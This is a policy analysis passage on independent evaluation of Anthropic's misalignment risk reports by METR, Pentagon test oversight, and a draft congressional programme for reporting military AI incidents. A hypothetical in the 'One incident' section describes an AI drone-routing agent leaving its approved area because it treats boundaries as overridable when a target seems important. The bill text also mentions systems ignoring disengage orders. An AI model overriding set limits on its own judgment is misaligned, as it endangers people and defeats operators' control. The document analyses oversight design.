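The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on the company's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public also convinced them that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

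METR has since gained much better access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff now have company equipment and space in Anthropic's offices. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company can no longer veto what they publish, though it can still require redactions. Anthropic's reasons for keeping some information private were that it could help malicious people and that it was commercially sensitive. The Pentagon protects test results for much the same reasons.

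Better access for METR did not give the public more evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

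The same project showed that a public summary can be accurate and still omit something important. In the public version of its report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, but less than twofold. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but thought the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

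The difference mattered because Anthropic had set an early-warning threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

METR's legal position is much weaker than DOT&E's. DOT&E can demand any relevant record in the department, and a major weapon cannot enter full-rate production until the office has reported. Anthropic gives METR access voluntarily. A month before the new arrangement, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argued that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had, and that METR had too few staff and was too close to the people it evaluated. METR had disclosed that some of its staff had strong social ties to employees of AI companies.

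The end of the veto answers part of this criticism, but not the point that access can be revoked. METR can now publish its conclusions about Anthropic's models, though, whereas the Pentagon's DOT&E has to keep many of its findings from the public.

Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control, so an outside evaluator cannot check a company's results against a standard. Cotra argues that researchers cannot develop such standards if they have to rely on opaque judgments. For a new field, this is a strong argument for publishing evidence as well as verdicts. Testers of guns and aircraft can draw on decades of shared methods, so other experts can learn more from a short summary of their work than from a similar summary of AI tests.

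METR's reviews also cover only some of what a military buyer needs to know. A model may be very unlikely to cause a catastrophe and still make frequent mistakes when it summarises intercepted messages. An army that wants to use it for that task would have to test it with its own analysts and messages.

### Custody of test data and reports to Congress

The right to see data is of little use if another organisation controls where they are stored. A contract stoppage disrupted DOT&E's access to the Institute for Defense Analyses' repository. GAO raised the idea of a government repository with the defence committees but made no formal recommendation. The Pentagon responded to GAO's draft with technical comments.

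A government repository would protect DOT&E from contract disputes and make it easier for analysts to compare faults across programmes. It would also hold records of many weapons' weaknesses in one place, making it an obvious target for spies. Separate compartments and a secure second copy would reduce that danger but cost more. The repository would also be incomplete if contracts let AI companies keep the records of what their models did to themselves. For the drone, the Army would need to require delivery of the images, the recogniser's outputs and the model version after every test.

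Kraus (2026) explains in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* that section 1061 of the defence act for fiscal 2026 increases congressional oversight of how the Pentagon uses autonomous weapons and lets Congress see the department's legal analysis.

Legal analysis is useful here only if it comes with the test results. Lawyers who review an armed version of the drone have to consider whether it can tell a tank from a bus full of civilians, which depends on how often the recogniser confuses them, at what distance and in what weather. A committee that receives the lawyers' conclusion without these figures cannot tell whether the lawyers relied on thousands of varied trials or on a contractor's demonstration on a clear day.

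## What would a reporting system for military AI incidents need?

In May 2026 a subcommittee of the House of Representatives drafted a single system for reporting AI incidents across the Pentagon. Congress had apparently not enacted it by early December. The draft covers near misses as well as accidents, and it would combine reports that now go to separate test teams, safety offices and programme offices. But the official who receives the reports need not be independent. That official also decides how serious each case is, and only the most serious class requires a confirmed remedy before troops use the AI system again.

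### What the House draft would require

The proposal began as section 1501 of H.R. 8800, the House version of the annual defence act. Under the draft in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, an incident is an event in which an AI system does at least one of four things:

- causes unintended harm to an operation, to safety or to security
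- operates outside approved safety, legal or mission limits
- materially degrades performance or reliability in real use or a realistic test
- behaves in a way that could foreseeably have caused significant unintended harm.

The last item covers near misses, which can reveal a danger before anyone dies. In the autumn of 1974 a United Airlines crew approaching Washington misunderstood an instruction, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain in Virginia. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach other airlines. Six weeks later a TWA crew descended too early on the same approach and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

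The draft also covers vulnerabilities, meaning weaknesses that could affect a mission, create a safety risk or lead to unintended behaviour. If soldiers discover that a common camouflage net hides tanks from a reconnaissance drone, they could report it before an enemy uses such a net.

The draft requires the Secretary of Defense to mandate "prompt" reports of both incidents and vulnerabilities to one official, but it gives no deadline. The official looks for trends, sends alerts and assigns each case to one of three levels.

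| Level of response | What the draft requires |
|---|---|
| Local | Nothing specific |
| Programme | The official coordinates whatever response the Secretary considers appropriate, such as retesting or limits on use |
| Department-wide | The same, plus a written corrective plan and confirmation that its measures are in place before use continues |

Even at the highest level, someone only has to confirm that the measures are in place, which is easier than showing that they work. The draft does not specify who confirms this, and its wording allows a plan with no measures at all.

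The programme must also have a way to obtain logs, system data and information about the model. But the section does not require AI systems to keep logs. American Patriot units in 1991 had no data recorders, so a right to see their records would have been of little use.

Access also depends on the government's rights to a contractor's data. Both the House and Senate bills would presume that the government has broad rights to what contractors deliver, unless a contractor proves otherwise. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) objects to this change and points out that the department can already negotiate for and buy extra rights. The new presumption might not cover a log that the supplier keeps on its own servers and never delivers.

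The Secretary must report to the defence committees each year from 2027 to 2031 on the number of cases, the trends and the corrective action. Each report must be unclassified, with a classified annex if necessary, but the department need not publish it.

### What became of the proposal

The House Armed Services Committee approved the bill by 44 votes to 12 on 4 June, according to BillTrack50 (2026). The version it reported on 15 June, reproduced in Bill Sponsor's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), moves the programme to section 1502 and adds two kinds of incident. One is a system's failure to respond to an operator's order to disengage. The other is behaviour that "raises concerns regarding system control and autonomy", which could describe almost any surprising action by an AI agent.

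The committee also required the annual report to describe each AI incident that kills or injures a member of any of five named services, and to give its cause. This requirement does not cover harm to civilians, allied troops or the department's own civilian staff. If investigators concluded that AI had contributed to the strike on the school in Minab, the incident would appear in the annual total, but the department would not have to describe it separately.

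The House passed the bill on 22 July by 216 votes to 212. *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026) reports that most Democrats voted against it because of the war in Iran. The close vote therefore shows little about support for incident reporting. The official record of the passed version, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. Congress, 2026), refers to section 2224b of Title 10, the number reserved for the new programme, so the bill probably still includes the programme, perhaps with changes.

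The Senate Armed Services Committee's bill, S. 4784, includes a "centralized incident reporting repository" in a wider section on how the department reviews autonomous weapons and AI, according to the committee's summary. The summary does not cover what would happen after a report arrives. The repository could be little more than a database, whereas the House programme would require someone to classify the cases and respond to the worst ones.

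Senate Democrats blocked that bill in July, also because of the war. The two chambers were still reconciling their versions on 6 October, when the Chamber of Commerce published its letter. In November *Defense, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee's summary of the Senate's spending bill, still cited the defence act by its Senate bill number, which suggests that no final act existed. If Congress does not pass one before its term ends in early January 2027, the next Congress will need new bills.

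Members of Congress have also introduced narrower proposals. A draft from Senator Gillibrand's office (2026) covers contractors that supply frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose AI, and its list of incidents begins with theft. She introduced what appears to be the same bill, U.S. Congress' *S. 4656* (2026), on 2 June. A House bill, listed in FastDemocracy's *Defense AI Reliability and Reporting Act* (2026), went to the Armed Services Committee on 31 August. For civilian AI, the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology run a voluntary programme for reporting flaws.

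### Aviation reports and software flaws

The House draft would direct the Pentagon to learn from existing safety-reporting and vulnerability-disclosure programmes. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System is probably the best-known safety-reporting programme. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew use it to report dangerous events and their own mistakes.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American civil aviation, pays for the system but does not run it. The FAA tried to collect such reports itself in 1975, but pilots did not want to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over in 1976. Its analysts can phone a reporter to clear up details before they remove names and other identifying information.

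In return, the FAA normally waives fines and suspensions for an unintentional violation if the person sends NASA a report within ten days. The person must not have committed another violation in the previous five years, and the waiver does not cover crimes or accidents. The FAA may still record the violation. Even this limited protection gives pilots a reason to report a mistake that nobody else noticed.

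NASA publishes many of the reports in a searchable database and sends alerts to organisations that can correct a hazard. It was receiving around 100,000 reports a year by the late 2010s. Nobody can say how many accidents these reports prevented, because training, radar and cockpit warnings improved over the same decades. NASA cannot order anyone to fix a hazard. The FAA keeps that power, which may be part of why pilots are willing to talk to NASA.

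In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, someone who finds a software flaw privately tells an organisation that can fix it, and the details become public only after a repair or an agreed delay. The Pentagon has run such a programme for its own networks since 2016 and had handled more than 50,000 reports by March 2024. The Pentagon promises not to take legal action against researchers who follow its rules, but they need its permission to publish their findings.

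| | Aviation system | Pentagon's vulnerability programme | House draft for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives reports? | NASA, which cannot punish pilots | The department's Cyber Crime Center | Any official the Secretary considers appropriate |
| What protection do reporters get? | Usually no fine or suspension for an unintentional violation | No legal action if they follow the rules | No retaliation by the department for the report alone |
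| What becomes public? | Reports without names | Details that the department agrees to release | Nothing, unless the department or Congress publishes it |
| How many reports? | About 100,000 a year | More than 50,000 in just over seven years | None yet |

A trial in 2021 and 2022 extended the Pentagon's programme to volunteer defence contractors. Researchers sent in 1,015 reports, of which 401 required action. An AI programme would also need people to sort reports, but the House section specifies no staff or budget for this. CDAO's Responsible AI Division, which might seem suited to the work, is already short of staff.

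The aviation model suits AI incidents better than the disclosure model does, because a soldier who reports an incident may have to admit a mistake, such as ignoring an alert, while a researcher who reports a software flaw usually doesn't. The disclosure model works well for vulnerabilities if suppliers accept reports from outsiders. Another section of the House bill would update the procurement rules to require many contractors to accept such reports about the information systems they use in government work, although officials could waive the requirement for national security or research.

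### One incident under the draft

Suppose an Army unit uses an AI agent to plan the routes of three reconnaissance drones. Its orders confine the drones to a marked area. One night the agent sends a drone four kilometres outside the area to get a better view of a truck. The drone crosses a corridor reserved for helicopters and returns six minutes later. No helicopter was flying, so nobody was hurt. A sergeant notices the drone's track the next morning.

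The event clearly counts as an incident because the agent operated outside approved limits, so the sergeant does not have to prove that a collision nearly happened. This is an advantage over the British rules, which would probably not require the unit to notify accident investigators. But the House definition works only if someone has approved a limit and written it down. If an officer had just told the unit to "stay near the valley", the sergeant would have to argue that the flight could foreseeably have caused significant harm.

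The sergeant sends in a report. To find the cause, investigators need the agent's instructions, its memory, the model version and a record of each command. If the supplier hosts the model and deletes these records after 24 hours, they may already be gone. The House bill would also require a registry of model versions on AI platforms that serve several parts of the department. The registry could help if the agent runs on such a platform, but it would not preserve the agent's memory.

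The official then has to choose a level. With one drone, no damage and no known cause, "local" looks reasonable. The unit might tell its operators to watch the map more closely, and the draft would require nothing more.

Now suppose the agent left the area because it treats boundaries as preferences that it can override when a target seems important enough. The Navy uses the same agent to direct unmanned boats, and a boat that crosses a boundary could enter another country's waters. This incident would need a department-wide response, but the official could know that only after an investigation. The draft requires the classification but sets no criteria for it. It also sets no deadline, appeals procedure or duty to review the level when new evidence arrives. It would be safer to treat the classification as provisional whenever the cause is unknown, and to ask every other user of the same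 model whether they have seen anything similar.

The official may also have reasons to prefer a lower level. A department-wide classification could stop both the Army and the Navy from using the agent until the corrective measures are in place. The draft allows the official to run the office that supplied the agent, in which case the official would be halting that office's own product. Someone from a testing or safety office would have less reason to choose a lower level. The draft could also require a verified repair whenever an AI system ignores a boundary or an order to stop, whatever the level, because the same failure could turn out worse for another unit than it did in the helicopter case.

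But if the agent also warns the unit about approaching enemy drones, switching it off for a month under a strict rule might be more dangerous than keeping it in use. A commander could keep using it with a separate program that blocks any route outside the area, as long as someone independent tests that program first.

### Contractors' objections and reporters' protection

Contractors have some reason to worry about the proposal. The law firm Wiley, which advises them, described their likely concerns in *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026). It called the definitions "incredibly broad" and noted that the draft does not define the harms it covers or make clear who has to report them. It also thought companies might hesitate to show the government unfinished models if they had to report every weakness.

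The concern about breadth is well founded. Near misses count only if the possible harm was "significant", and lost performance only if it was "material", but the first two kinds of incident have no such threshold. If a million staff each asked a chatbot one question a day, and one answer in 10,000 caused some small unintended harm, full reporting would produce 100 reports a day, or 36,500 a year. That is more than a third of the number NASA receives from civil aviation. Most would be trivial, and serious cases could easily get lost among them. The department could let users report minor errors with one click and reserve full investigations for broken limits, failed stop commands and possible injuries.

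Reporting rules are harder to set for unfinished models because faults are normal in development. A company that finds and fixes 200 of them before delivery has probably done good work, and an exemption for early development would spare it a lot of paperwork. However, the department sometimes gives prototypes to working units, so the exemption should end when troops start to rely on a system, even if the contract still calls it a prototype.

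In *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons*, Rocco explained that the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the Senate's repository as a way to track when AI systems break down. That is a good reason to collect reports, but it does not answer the contractors' complaint about the burden. The House draft partly addresses this complaint by calling for non-punitive reporting and protecting proprietary information.

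Wiley also warned that the protection for reporters may be weaker than contractors would like. The wording supports this, since it only bars the department from punishing a person "on the basis of that report alone". If a drone operator reports that they ignored an alert, the department could still punish them for ignoring it. The FAA's waiver deals with this situation.

The draft forbids retaliation only "by the Department". An engineer whose employer fires them for reporting a fault would have to rely on other laws. These protect employees of defence contractors who disclose certain serious matters, including a substantial and specific danger to public safety, but they might not cover a report of a six-minute detour that harmed nobody. The draft also does not guarantee that a reporter's name will be kept secret. Even if the name were removed, people might still be able to identify the reporter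 in a unit with only one sergeant on the night shift.

The Senate committee's bill would direct GAO to study the Pentagon's whistleblower protections and its use of nondisclosure agreements. The results could help Congress improve the House text but would come too late for this year's bill.

### Why more reports can be good news

The House draft requires the department to tell Congress how many reports it receives. If the number rose from 100 in the first year to 240 in the second, a newspaper might conclude that military AI had become more than twice as dangerous.

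The number of reports depends on how many incidents happen and what share of them people report. If staff reported 10% of 1,000 incidents in the first year and 40% of 600 in the second, reports would rise by 140%, from 100 to 240, while incidents fell by 40%.

Reports to NASA's aviation safety system rose from about 5,000 a year in its early period to roughly 100,000 a year later, while fatal airline accidents in the United States became much rarer. Something similar happened in software security in 2024, when the developers of Linux, a widely used operating system, began to assign their own entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities and to list almost any bug that might affect security. They added thousands of entries that year, many more than the year before, mainly because the listing rules had changed.

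A rise in reports can also mean that there are more incidents, so Congress would need other figures to interpret it. Auditors could examine the logs of randomly chosen missions, count the incidents and check how many staff had reported. If they found 50 incidents and staff had reported 20 of them, the reporting rate would be about 40%, and 240 reports would imply about 600 incidents. With a sample that small, the true total could plausibly range from roughly 450 to 900. The audit would also miss incidents that leave no trace in the logs, such as an operator trusting a wrong answer.

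The department should also report how many hours each system was used, because 600 incidents in 10,000 hours are worse than 600 in 100,000. Deaths and crashes are harder to hide than near misses, so their numbers are less sensitive to changes in reporting. If reports of near misses rise while crashes per flying hour fall, people are probably reporting more of them, but if both rise, the systems may well be getting worse.

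The House draft would require none of these comparisons. A total alone could discourage reporting if officials or members of Congress used it to rank programmes. A manager with 50 reports would look worse than one with five, even if the second manager had fewer only because staff were afraid to report.
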